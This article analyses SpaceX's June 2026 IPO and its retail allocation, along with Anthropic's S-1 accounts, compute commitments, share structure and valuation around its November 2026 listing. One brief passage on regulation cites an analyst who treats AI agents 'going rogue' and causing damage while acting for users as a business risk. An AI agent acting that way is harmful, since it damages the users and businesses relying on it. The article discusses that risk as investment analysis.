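Crypto companies tried again at the IPO, this time with tokens that would be backed by listed shares. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* that Binance Wallet offered tokens for $87.15, the IPO price plus a 5% fee. Within hours, customers committed $500 million, the most Binance would accept.

Minutes after trading began, Binance Wallet announced that it hadn't obtained enough shares. It promised to refund everyone and to divide the tokens it had among eligible customers for free. The customers lost no money, but they had tied it up for a day, and most of them missed the rise when Anthropic opened at $111.50, 28% above the price they had agreed to pay. Binance Wallet had also failed to get enough shares for its SpaceX offer in June.

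Kraken, another crypto exchange, took requests on similar terms and guaranteed nothing. The token company Ondo didn't promise the IPO price and planned to start selling its Anthropic token once the shares were trading. That made its offer easier to fulfill, but by then anyone with an ordinary brokerage account could buy the stock. A buyer who paid the opening price, through a token or a broker, was down 18% by 27 November.

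## SpaceX's IPO in June 2026: about a fifth of the shares for retail investors

Individuals who received shares in SpaceX's IPO owned the stock directly, bought it at the same price as institutions and paid no fund fees. In August, SpaceX's IPO was the latest evidence investors waiting for Anthropic's had of how much stock they could get in an IPO and how those shares might perform.

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, a total of $75 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this price valued the company at roughly $1.77 trillion. The underwriters, the banks that buy a company's new shares and resell them to investors, also used an option to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price, bringing the total to $86.2 billion.

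SpaceX first planned to offer individuals as much as 30% of the shares, or about $22.5 billion of stock. Individuals ended up with about $15 billion, or 20%, according to Lipschultz's *SpaceX shares close 19% higher after historic US$75 billion IPO*. Demand from institutions might explain the cut, since they ordered about $250 billion. Retail orders weren't short, because individuals asked for more than $100 billion.

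### The claim of a record

Retail investors usually get 5% to 10% of a US IPO, according to Fidelity's *SpaceX IPO explained* (2026). *SpaceX IPO* (Evans, 2026) called the 20% allocation a record but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth, told McGee, Sriram and Saini of Reuters that the allocation was by far the highest he had seen in decades on Wall Street.

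SpaceX's retail share wasn't a record as a percentage of the offering. Saudi Aramco, whose 2019 IPO was the largest before SpaceX's, sold individuals a third of the shares on offer. In 2021 the broker Robinhood planned to reserve 20% to 35% of its IPO for its customers.

SpaceX's retail allocation was almost certainly the largest in dollars of any US IPO. The biggest previous US IPO, Alibaba's in 2014, raised $25 billion, so individuals would have had to buy 60% of it to match the $15 billion allocated to them in SpaceX's. Advisor Perspectives' *The Trillion-Dollar Trio Goes Public* (2026), which puts the retail share in the low 20s, calls it only among the largest for a US IPO of this size, but the comparison is weak because no other US IPO has come close to this size.

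### How a retail allocation works

A retail allocation passes through the underwriters and then the brokers before it reaches customers. In SpaceX's case the process went as follows:

1. The company and its underwriters set shares aside and chose the brokers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and Morgan Stanley's E\*TRADE.
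2. Each broker decided which customers could apply. Schwab required $100,000 in the account. Fidelity lowered its minimum from $500,000 to $2,000, and the other three had none, according to Ma's *How retail investors can participate in the SpaceX IPO* (2026).
3. Customers submitted an "indication of interest", a request for a number of shares that didn't yet commit them to buy. Fidelity accepted requests for anything from one share to a million.
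4. On the evening of 11 June, when SpaceX confirmed the price, customers had to confirm their requests, which turned them into orders.
5. The brokers divided up the shares they had received. A broker can give everyone the same number, fill the same percentage of each order or hold a lottery. Fidelity planned to give some shares to every customer who confirmed, and to use a lottery if it didn't have enough.
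6. Customers learned the result on the morning of 12 June and had to pay within one business day of the start of trading.

Individuals could sell their shares as soon as trading began, but brokers may punish "flipping", or selling soon after an IPO. Quick sales push the price down while the underwriters are trying to keep it steady. A Fidelity customer who sold within 15 days lost access to IPOs through the firm for six months. A second offense brought a one-year ban, and a third brought a permanent one.

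SpaceX also reserved up to 5% of the shares for certain employees and people its executives chose, who could include their friends and family. These buyers paid $135 too, and no lock-up applied to their shares.

Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO*, by the law firm that advised the underwriters, lists retail offers in twelve countries outside the United States, including Canada, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) capped its European Union offer at 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the base offering.

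### What customers received

Every eligible customer who requested shares through the five US brokers got at least one, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). Moneywise reported that 855,424 people got shares through Robinhood. But large orders fared badly. The table combines Reddit posts that McGee and colleagues found, the case of Robinhood customer Marvin Jung from Star-Telegram's *SpaceX IPO creates a tough call for small investors*, and Evans's figures for Britain.

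| Order | Received | Portion filled |
|---|---|---|
| British investors, up to 20 shares | All of it | 100% |
| Reddit user, 1,000 shares | 85 shares | 8.5% |
| Reddit user, 555 shares | 10 shares | 1.8% |
| Marvin Jung, 1,000 shares | 17 shares | 1.7% |
| Reddit user, 250 shares | Nothing | 0% |
| All retail investors, over $100 billion | About $15 billion | Under 15% |

The user who got nothing may have missed the confirmation step, failed to meet a broker's conditions or applied through another firm.

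About 100,000 people in Britain bought £271 million of stock, an average of roughly 27 shares each. The British offer filled 61% of orders completely. Small orders did so well there that the overall figure of 15% is a poor guide to what any one person could expect.

Institutions still got a larger share of what they asked for than individuals did. They received about $60 billion of the base offering, or 24% of their orders, although nearly a third of the firms that applied got nothing. The percentages for both groups probably understate how much of the real demand was met, because investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want.

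### First-day trading

SpaceX opened at $150 on 12 June and closed at $160.95. More than 500 million shares were traded, the second-highest first-day volume for a Nasdaq IPO after Facebook's 580 million in 2012, according to Gerut.

Vanda Research estimated that individuals bought about $118 million more SpaceX stock than they sold that day. According to Rallies' summary of the data, this beat the previous first-day record for net buying, $92 million, set by the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2021. Vanda put total retail trading in SpaceX at $669 million. If that includes both purchases and sales, individuals bought about $394 million of stock and sold about $276 million.

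Those sales equaled less than 2% of the stock that individuals had received in the IPO. Most of these investors therefore seem to have kept their shares on the first day, although Vanda doesn't capture every retail trade. Jung sold his 17 shares that day for $160 each, a profit of $425.

Reuters reported a much higher figure for net buying, $453 million, also from Vanda. This is hard to reconcile with the later data, in which individuals' net purchases of all single stocks that day totaled only $209 million. The Reuters figure may have been preliminary or may have measured total trading.

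Even the later figure leaves out a lot of buying abroad. South Koreans, who couldn't take part in the IPO, bought a net $796 million of SpaceX shares on the first day, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Drew $800 Million From Korean Investors on Trading Debut* (2026). That was almost seven times Vanda's total. Nayar (2026) reported in *SPCX Stock Sees Record Retail Frenzy* that Vanda's count passed $405 million over the first five trading days, a first-week record.

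Hogan partly credited retail buying for the first-day rise. It may have contributed, but the individuals Vanda tracks accounted for less than 1% of the day's trading, which totaled about $80 billion (500 million shares at around $160).

### The share price since June

The table compares the stock's price with its offer price of $135, which people who received shares in the IPO paid. The June figures after the first day come from Advisor Perspectives. Gerut's article of 22 July has the available price nearest the one-month mark, and the autumn closes come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). The last row is calculated back from the percentage gain in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

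| Date in 2026 | Price | Change from the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, open | $150.00 | +11% |
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | +19% |
| 16 June, peak | $225.64 | +67% |
| 23 June, low | $147.11 | +9% |
| 29 June | about $153 | +13% |
| July | about $160 | +19% |
| 20 August, close | $134 | −1% |
| 23 September, close | $148.36 | +10% |
| 23 October, close | $147.49 | +9% |
| 4 December, close | about $132 | −2% |

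Fidelity customers who wanted to avoid a ban had to hold their shares through the June peak. They could first sell without a penalty on Monday 29 June, when they would have made about 13%.

The early prices were unstable partly because so few shares could trade. The base offering was about 4% of the company, and existing holders had agreed to a lock-up. Index funds added to demand in early July, because Nasdaq had changed its rules to let very large companies join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. BNP Paribas estimated that this would lead to about $8 billion of buying in the first month.

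The supply of shares then grew in stages. Musk and some large holders, who together owned more than 60% of the company before the IPO, accepted restrictions on selling that last a year or more. Most other holders could sell up to 20% of their shares after SpaceX's second-quarter results, which Advisor Perspectives expected around 6 August. They could sell another 7% at each of five dates, starting 70 days after the IPO, and a further 28% after the third-quarter results. The rest becomes available after 180 days, or around 8 December.

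The $134 close on 20 August came on the 70th day, so new supply is a plausible cause of the fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because the price recovered to $148 by late September while more shares became available.

### Why companies sell to individuals

Elon Musk promised in 2024 that if any of his private companies went public, he would prioritize retail investors, especially Tesla shareholders.

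Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, gave a less flattering explanation in October, when Anthropic was considering a retail allocation of up to 20%. He said individuals are "less sensitive to price", which lets banks charge more for the shares than institutions alone would support (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*).

For example, suppose a company wants to sell 100 shares. Institutions would buy all 100 at $120 but only 80 at $135, while individuals would buy 20 at either price. If the company sells only to institutions, it has to accept $120 to sell all 100. If it includes individuals, it can sell them all at $135, so the institutions also pay $15 more per share.

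Supporters of retail allocations reply that they let individuals buy at a price usually reserved for institutions. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, a leading IPO researcher, estimates that institutions get around 95% of the shares in popular offerings, according to Fundstrat's *How to Buy SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic Before IPOs?* (2026). Investors who don't get an allocation have to wait until trading starts, when the price is often higher. SpaceX's IPO buyers paid 10% less than people who bought when trading opened.

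Both arguments can be right. Individuals may get the same price as institutions while their demand raises that price for everyone. Whether they benefit depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

SpaceX's order book gives Rolfes's argument little support. Institutions ordered more than three times the entire base offering at $135, so the banks could apparently have sold every share without individuals. The banks also cut the retail portion from 30% to 20%, which would have been strange if they had needed retail money to support the price. SpaceX announced the fixed price on 3 June, a week before Fidelity stopped taking requests, so late retail orders didn't push the price up.

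But retail enthusiasm may have influenced the price indirectly. The banks knew about Musk's following when they helped set the price, and some institutions may have ordered shares because they expected to sell them to individuals for more. The size of the institutional orders doesn't rule this out.

The later share price doesn't suggest that IPO buyers overpaid by much. On the first day, the $135 offer price looked too low, and individuals had a paper gain of about $2.9 billion on their $15 billion of stock. By 4 December, the share price was 2% below the offer price. Individuals who sold in June or July did well from their access, while those who still held their shares had roughly broken even.

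Most of the people who overpaid bought on the exchange. Someone who bought at the first day's close had lost 18% by 4 December, and someone who bought at the peak had lost 41%. Joseph Gutheinz, a lawyer and retired NASA investigator, told Reuters he had bought $100,000 of shares at $161 and was happy to be invested, "win or lose". His shares would have been worth about $82,000 on 4 December. Rolfes's description of individuals as insensitive to price fits buyers like him, but they bought after the IPO, so their orders did not raise the offer price.

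A related complaint is that retail demand lets earlier investors cash out. A week before the listing, the venture capitalist Brad Gerstner said of retail demand for private companies, "We are selling into this," according to Benzinga's *Retail Chases Space X, Anthropic IPOs* (2026). He was talking about private-market sales. In its IPO, SpaceX sold only new shares, so the money went to the company. Its early investors, who had paid an average of $6.48 a share according to Gerut, had to wait for the lock-up to loosen in August before selling.

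### What investors took from it in August

The main advice for Anthropic was not to buy on the first day. Advisor Perspectives told financial advisers on 11 August to keep any such investment small, avoid the first few weeks and treat the end of each lock-up stage as a known increase in the supply of shares. Waiting would have worked with SpaceX, since someone who bought on 20 August paid 17% less than the first day's close. Gerut had given similar advice in July, citing Ritter's finding that the median IPO is about 26% below its first-day close after three years.

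Anthropic was also considering a different arrangement from SpaceX's. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in late August that existing holders might be able to sell some stock in the offering itself, with longer lock-ups than usual afterward. This could put more shares on the market at the start and delay later sales. Some of the IPO buyers' money would also go to existing holders.

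Another concern was whether individual investors would have enough money left. Axios' *SpaceX IPO tests depth of retail investors' pockets* (2026) reported that, for the first time since March 2020, they had been net sellers of single stocks for nearly three days running before the SpaceX listing. Some were probably raising cash to buy SpaceX shares.

SpaceX's IPO also gave investors in August a reason to wait for Anthropic's IPO instead of buying a fund. The British investors who got 20 SpaceX shares each paid $2,700, all of it for SpaceX stock. To get $2,700 of Anthropic stock through VCX on 12 August, an investor would have needed to spend about $17,800, or about $8,600 if Anthropic then listed at the predicted $2 trillion. The rest would have gone toward the fund's other holdings and its premium. Waiting was less attractive for someone who wanted $50,000 of Anthropic stock, because brokers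 had filled only a small part of many large orders for SpaceX shares.

The British investment platform AJ Bell focused on valuation and the fear of missing out. Its *Learning from SpaceX*, published on 18 August, advised readers to compare a company's value with its sales, and noted that SpaceX had listed at 91 times sales. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would have cost about 43 times its second-quarter revenue scaled up to a full year. That was less than half SpaceX's multiple, but Anthropic would still have needed years of rapid growth to justify the price.

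## Simon Edelsten's warning about Anthropic's business, and what the accounts later showed

On 25 August, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia republished *What retail investors need to know before jumping into Anthropic’s IPO* (Edelsten, 2026), a commentary by Simon Edelsten, a fund manager who writes for the Financial Times. According to the broadcaster's summary, Edelsten too thought that investors shouldn't rush in, and that Anthropic faced many business risks.

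Edelsten wrote his column two months before the public could read Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and filed an amended version covering the third quarter a week later. Investors who waited could judge the business by those figures before the IPO. People who bought VCX in the week before his column appeared paid a large premium for a fund whose biggest holding had published no accounts.

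Anthropic's filings and other analysts' research describe the company's risks in detail, though their lists may differ from Edelsten's.

### The accounts and the $104 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to SmartAsset. The company took in slightly more than that in the first three months of 2026. The table's figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

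| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | about 3% more than all of 2025 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Over the nine months, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104.0 billion, which CMC Markets (2026) describes as largely non-cash. Operating losses were about $1.3 billion, and nearly all the rest came from convertible notes, which are loans the holder can exchange for shares.

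Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million through a note that converts into 10 million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $30, the company owes the investor stock worth $300 million and has to record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though it pays no cash. The more the shares rise, the bigger the loss it reports, until the investor converts the note and the debt disappears.

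Anthropic's shares rose steeply in 2026, so its notes produced very large losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, dismisses the first-half loss for this reason and points out that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months.

Converting the notes would dilute other shareholders by creating new shares. Amazon's notes alone could become about 1.54 billion shares, or 12% of the number that existed at the IPO. Investors can allow for this by counting those shares when they value the company, and the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation appears to include them.

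### Fast growth without long contracts

About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or roughly 80%, came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses have contracts that let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, which is less than it sold in the second quarter.

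So far, customers have spent much more instead of leaving. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous 12 months, and about 250 of them had each brought in over $10 million.

Those figures were far better than outsiders had expected. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who commented on retail allocations, had assumed 140% retention, with an upper bound of 170%, in a June research note (Rolfes, 2026, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*).

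However, retention measures how much customers have increased their spending, and investors can't use it to predict how long that will last. A company whose AI bill has grown ninefold in a year has good reason to look for savings. ION Analytics raised this doubt before the listing, noting that people still disagreed about whether the efficiency gains from AI agents justified the cost of running them.

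Anthropic's growth was already slowing in August, when investors were buying the funds. Its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so if the company measured both the same way, sales rose only modestly in August and September.

Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. His explanation is reassuring about demand for AI but less so about customer loyalty, since it implies that customers will move some of their work when a rival has a better model.

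### Cheaper rival models

In an interview published before the S-1, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said Nvidia could put pressure on Anthropic's prices because it makes its money from chips and can offer AI models cheaply to sell more chips. Nvidia was reportedly developing open models, which other companies can run and adapt themselves.

Anthropic's prices had started to fall by the autumn. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. It would have risen by about $6.0 billion without the price cuts and discounts, assuming customers had used Claude just as much.

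Rolfes argues in his June note that Anthropic's protection comes from how deeply customers have built Claude into their work. He expected any lead in benchmark scores to last only six to 12 months, but thought a company that had rebuilt its software development around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would find it hard to switch. By his figures, Claude had 54% of the business market for AI coding. He acknowledges that this also makes Anthropic heavily dependent on one use of AI. The third-quarter slowdown suggests that switching may be easier than he thought, although one quarter isn't much evidence.

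Anthropic's heavy spending on developing new models leaves it far less room to cut prices than the cost of serving customers alone would suggest. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At half the price and the same usage, it would have received 50 cents and still spent 15, leaving 70% of its revenue to cover model development and other costs.

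### Why estimates of the margin range from 44% to 85%

A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. Anthropic had sales of $16.3 billion in the first half and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, so its gross margin was about 85%. Rolfes had estimated 44% in June and was still using that figure in the interview.

He reached the lower number by subtracting all of Anthropic's spending on computing. The company had spent 71 cents of each revenue dollar on computing in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second, which left 29% and 44%. Much of that computing goes into training and testing future models. In its accounts, Anthropic counts that spending as research and development, so it doesn't reduce the gross margin.

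The 85% figure helps estimate how much Anthropic earns from an extra sale. Rolfes's figure is a better guide to what the whole business might earn, because Anthropic can't stop training models for long without losing customers to companies that keep training theirs. An investor who treats training as an optional expense will overestimate the company's value.

The S-1 figures suggest that Rolfes's estimate was reasonable or even a little high. Herrera and Kahn put spending on research computing at $9.7 billion in the first half, in addition to the $2.4 billion cost of revenue. Together these come to 74% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 26%. But the $9.7 billion may already include the cost of serving customers, since Rolfes's two quarterly ratios imply total computing costs of about $9.8 billion for the half. In that case, the margin was about 40%.

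Hawthorne (2026) also found in *Where Anthropic's Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters* that computing takes more than half of revenue. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic says its revenue is more than double its computing costs. That contradicts both calculations, unless the company was describing a later period or leaving out some of the spending.

#### The third-quarter test

Rolfes expected the third quarter to show whether Anthropic's margins were really improving. The company had been paying a discounted rate for computing power from SpaceX and would start paying the full price of $1.25 billion a month in July. Rolfes wrote that if costs rose again relative to revenue, the second-quarter improvement would have been a matter of timing.

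Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and certain charitable charges, did fall, from 19% to 15%. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. These purchases equaled 29% of revenue.

The quarter's $567 million operating loss includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted profit was also slightly higher in dollars than in the second quarter, because revenue grew faster than the margin shrank.

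### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts for future capacity to avoid buying it at short notice. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and six times the $146.6 billion it had available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September.

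Rijo says the payments are spread over about two decades, so they average around $45 billion a year. That would be two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue if revenue stayed at $68 billion. Payments could be higher in the early years, since the Google commitment alone comes to $121.3 billion by 2033.

On the day the S-1 appeared, Nigel Green, the founder of the financial advice firm deVere, objected in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO asks the public to carry the risk* (2026) that shareholders would bear this risk without getting control or dividends. He put the compute commitments at $518 billion.

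The case for the commitments is that Anthropic can't sell computing power it doesn't have. Rolfes warned before the S-1 that if data centers opened late, the company would have to limit usage, turn away new customers or pay more for scarce capacity elsewhere. The expensive purchases in the third quarter fit that warning, but growing demand alone may also explain them. Long contracts lower the cost of each unit of computing, but they become a burden if customers use less than Anthropic planned for.

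Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses discounts for signing non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. According to Mowshowitz, it also still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, so it could survive a bad year or two.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, together own more than a quarter of its shares, and offer AI models of their own. In October, Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business came to at least $389.9 billion. Of that, at least $110 billion was for Amazon and $114.5 billion was for Google, which left up to $165 billion for SpaceX and Microsoft.

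SpaceX's AI business competes directly with Anthropic. Under the deal that investors knew about in June, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Under the contract, Anthropic could therefore leave cheaply, but SpaceX could withdraw the capacity just as quickly. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

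Cloud companies also help finance the AI companies that buy from them, which Rolfes described as a way to keep the money circulating. These deals can make demand look stronger than it would be if AI companies had to raise the money elsewhere. They also mean that a loss of confidence in AI could hit Anthropic's funding and its supply of computing power at the same time. But Amazon and Google would damage their own investments if they cut Anthropic off, so they have a reason to be patient in a downturn.

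The relationship also affects how much revenue Anthropic reports. Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a cost, whereas Rolfes says OpenAI would report $80 under its arrangement with Microsoft.

Rolfes estimated in June that revenue connected to Amazon and Google might be 15% to 30% of the total. If 30% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept a fifth of the money, reporting those sales as OpenAI does would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6%. That difference matters for comparisons with OpenAI, but it affects Anthropic's valuation much less than the margin does.

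### Regulation and safety incidents

Rolfes treated AI models "going rogue" as an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents more freedom. Agents can write and run code, use computers and act for their users, so a failure can do more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot. He expected such failures to lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower sales and a loss of trust among businesses.

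He was less worried about regulation itself, which he saw as standards that companies have to meet. That seems too relaxed, because a rule that delays a new model by several months would be expensive for a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best. Rolfes's own list also includes tighter regulation as a result of accidents.

Anthropic's own safety rules could also slow it down. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In the November amendment, the company warned that it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rijo says could trigger extra safeguards. Shareholders might gain if Claude speeds up Anthropic's research, but those safeguards could delay the resulting models.

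Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He notes that the company says it will lose to rivals if its models don't help build their successors, and that it won't slow development on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to pace the development of new models. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than stopping alone, but it would still make it harder to achieve the growth that shareholders have paid for.

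The accounts don't help investors much in judging this risk. Nine months without a ruinous accident is weak evidence about the chance of one, particularly when the next models will be more capable and have access to more systems.

### What shareholders control

People who bought shares in the IPO have almost no say in how Anthropic operates. The company has five classes of stock, and only two carry a right to its profits.

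| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
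| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Trust's members have no financial interest in the company and choose most of its directors. Their job is to help it balance profit with its public purpose. With their 50.1%, the founders can outvote everyone else for the remaining seats, so public shareholders can't elect a director the founders oppose. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely.

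Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than those at most companies to put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders would have a hard time challenging a decision to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

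Founder control is common at large technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, and shareholders in both have done well. Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual because a trust with no financial stake appoints most of the board. Morningstar suggests that this may benefit the public but not Anthropic's public shareholders. The structure might help them indirectly if it makes banks and hospitals trust Claude more, but nobody has measured this effect.

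In practice, unhappy shareholders can only sell. Saba Capital could buy a tenth of DXYZ and hope to press its managers for changes, but the same approach would not work at Anthropic without the founders' support.

### What a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion annualizes to $68 billion, so the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times annualized sales. Investors in the May funding round had valued the company at 20.5 times its run rate. Investors in November paid a slightly higher multiple for a company that was growing more slowly, although they also had its accounts to examine.

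The multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure an analyst uses. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published on 6 September, calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 42.6 times the run rate from May. Rolfes used the July figure and got about 31. Third-quarter revenue would have given a multiple of 29.

A multiple of sales also doesn't reflect how much of those sales will eventually become profit. In his June note, Rolfes addresses this by working backwards from the price to the free cash flow Anthropic would need in 2030. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs, taxes and investment. He assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030.

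Let F be free cash flow in 2030, r the return investors want and g the later growth rate. In 2030 the company would be worth about F / (r − g). Investors buying four years earlier would pay less, because they want to earn r in each of those years. The value today is therefore

V = F / ((r − g) × (1 + r)⁴)

With Rolfes's rates, the valuation is about 7.1 times free cash flow in 2030, so a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires $212 billion. The same formula gives $137 billion for the $965 billion valuation, slightly above Rolfes's range of $120 billion to $135 billion.

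The next table shows the revenue that would generate $212 billion of free cash flow at different margins, and the annual growth needed to reach that revenue from $68 billion.

| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,062 billion | 99% |
| 30% | $708 billion | 80% |
| 40% | $531 billion | 67% |
| 50% | $425 billion | 58% |

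Rolfes thought a business that kept 40% to 50% of its revenue after computing costs could eventually turn 30% to 35% of revenue into free cash flow. At 30%, Anthropic would need about as much revenue as Walmart has today. The table excludes any cash Anthropic generates before 2030 and the $131 billion it already has, which would lower the requirement by a little under a tenth.

Anthropic has recently grown far faster than 80% a year. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and even the slower growth of 47% in one quarter would more than quadruple revenue if sustained for a year. But growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and Anthropic expects its own to fall.

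Anthropic's projections for 2028 are also lower than investors might hope after seeing the table. Rolfes cites projected revenue of up to $200 billion that year, which would require growth of about 70% a year from the third-quarter level. Revenue would then have to grow by 63% to 88% in each of the next two years to reach the amounts in the 40% and 30% rows.

If Anthropic were growing at 80% a year and had a single year with no growth, its revenue in 2030 would be 44% lower than planned. At the same margin, the company's value would also be 44% lower. Losing customers, running out of computing power or having to delay a model are therefore serious risks at this price, even if none of them would threaten the company's survival.

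### Bullish and bearish estimates

Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, published a much higher valuation than Rolfes had in June. On 9 November, *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gave $1.7 trillion as the base case, alongside more optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. The table compares the base case with Rolfes's estimates. The last column divides each valuation by about 18.1 billion shares, the number implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 a share.

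| Estimate | Value of Anthropic | Approximate value per share |
|---|---|---|
| Rolfes, bear case, June | $180 billion to $290 billion | $10 to $16 |
| Rolfes, base case, June | $550 billion to $875 billion | $30 to $48 |
| Rolfes, bull case, June | $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion | $64 to $91 |
| IPO price, November | $1.5 trillion | $83 |
| Morningstar, base case, November | $1.7 trillion | $94 |

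Rolfes's bear case assumed that Anthropic would keep less than 35% of its revenue after computing costs and have sales of $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030. A first-half margin of 26% would fit the first assumption, but one of 40% would not. The sales assumption now looks very low, since Anthropic expects to reach $200 billion in 2028. All his estimates are somewhat out of date, because he made them when the company's run rate was about $47 billion and he hadn't seen its accounts.

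The optimists have good evidence. Anthropic's customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier, and the company was close to breaking even while paying to develop new models. It had also spent little of the money it had raised. Morningstar kept its valuation unchanged on the first day of trading and said it was confident that the company would do well on adoption, capabilities and profiting from both.

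Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, also recommended the shares at the start of December. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), he set a price target 13% above the market price and called investors' attitude to AI "too bearish".

Analysts who agree about the business can still value it very differently, because they have to choose the return that investors should demand. If that return is 10% a year instead of 12%, the cash flow needed to justify a $1.5 trillion valuation falls from $212 billion to $154 billion. With a 40% free cash flow margin, Anthropic would then need revenue of $384 billion in 2030, which it could reach by growing 54% a year. An investor who considers Anthropic unusually risky should demand a higher return, and at 15% the required cash flow would be about $315 billion.

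## Anthropic's IPO in November 2026: who got shares and how they fared

Retail investors bought about 15% of the shares in Anthropic's IPO, at the same $83 as institutions. On 24 November, its fourth day of trading, the stock closed at $81.91. Anyone with a brokerage account could then buy as many shares as they liked for less than the IPO's buyers had paid. By 3 December the price was about $121.

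### From the public S-1 to the $83 price

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October without setting the price or the number of shares. Two days later, Dina reported that the company might sell up to 20% of the offering to individuals. Senator Elizabeth Warren was meanwhile demanding answers about the risks of AI, but the offering went ahead three weeks later.

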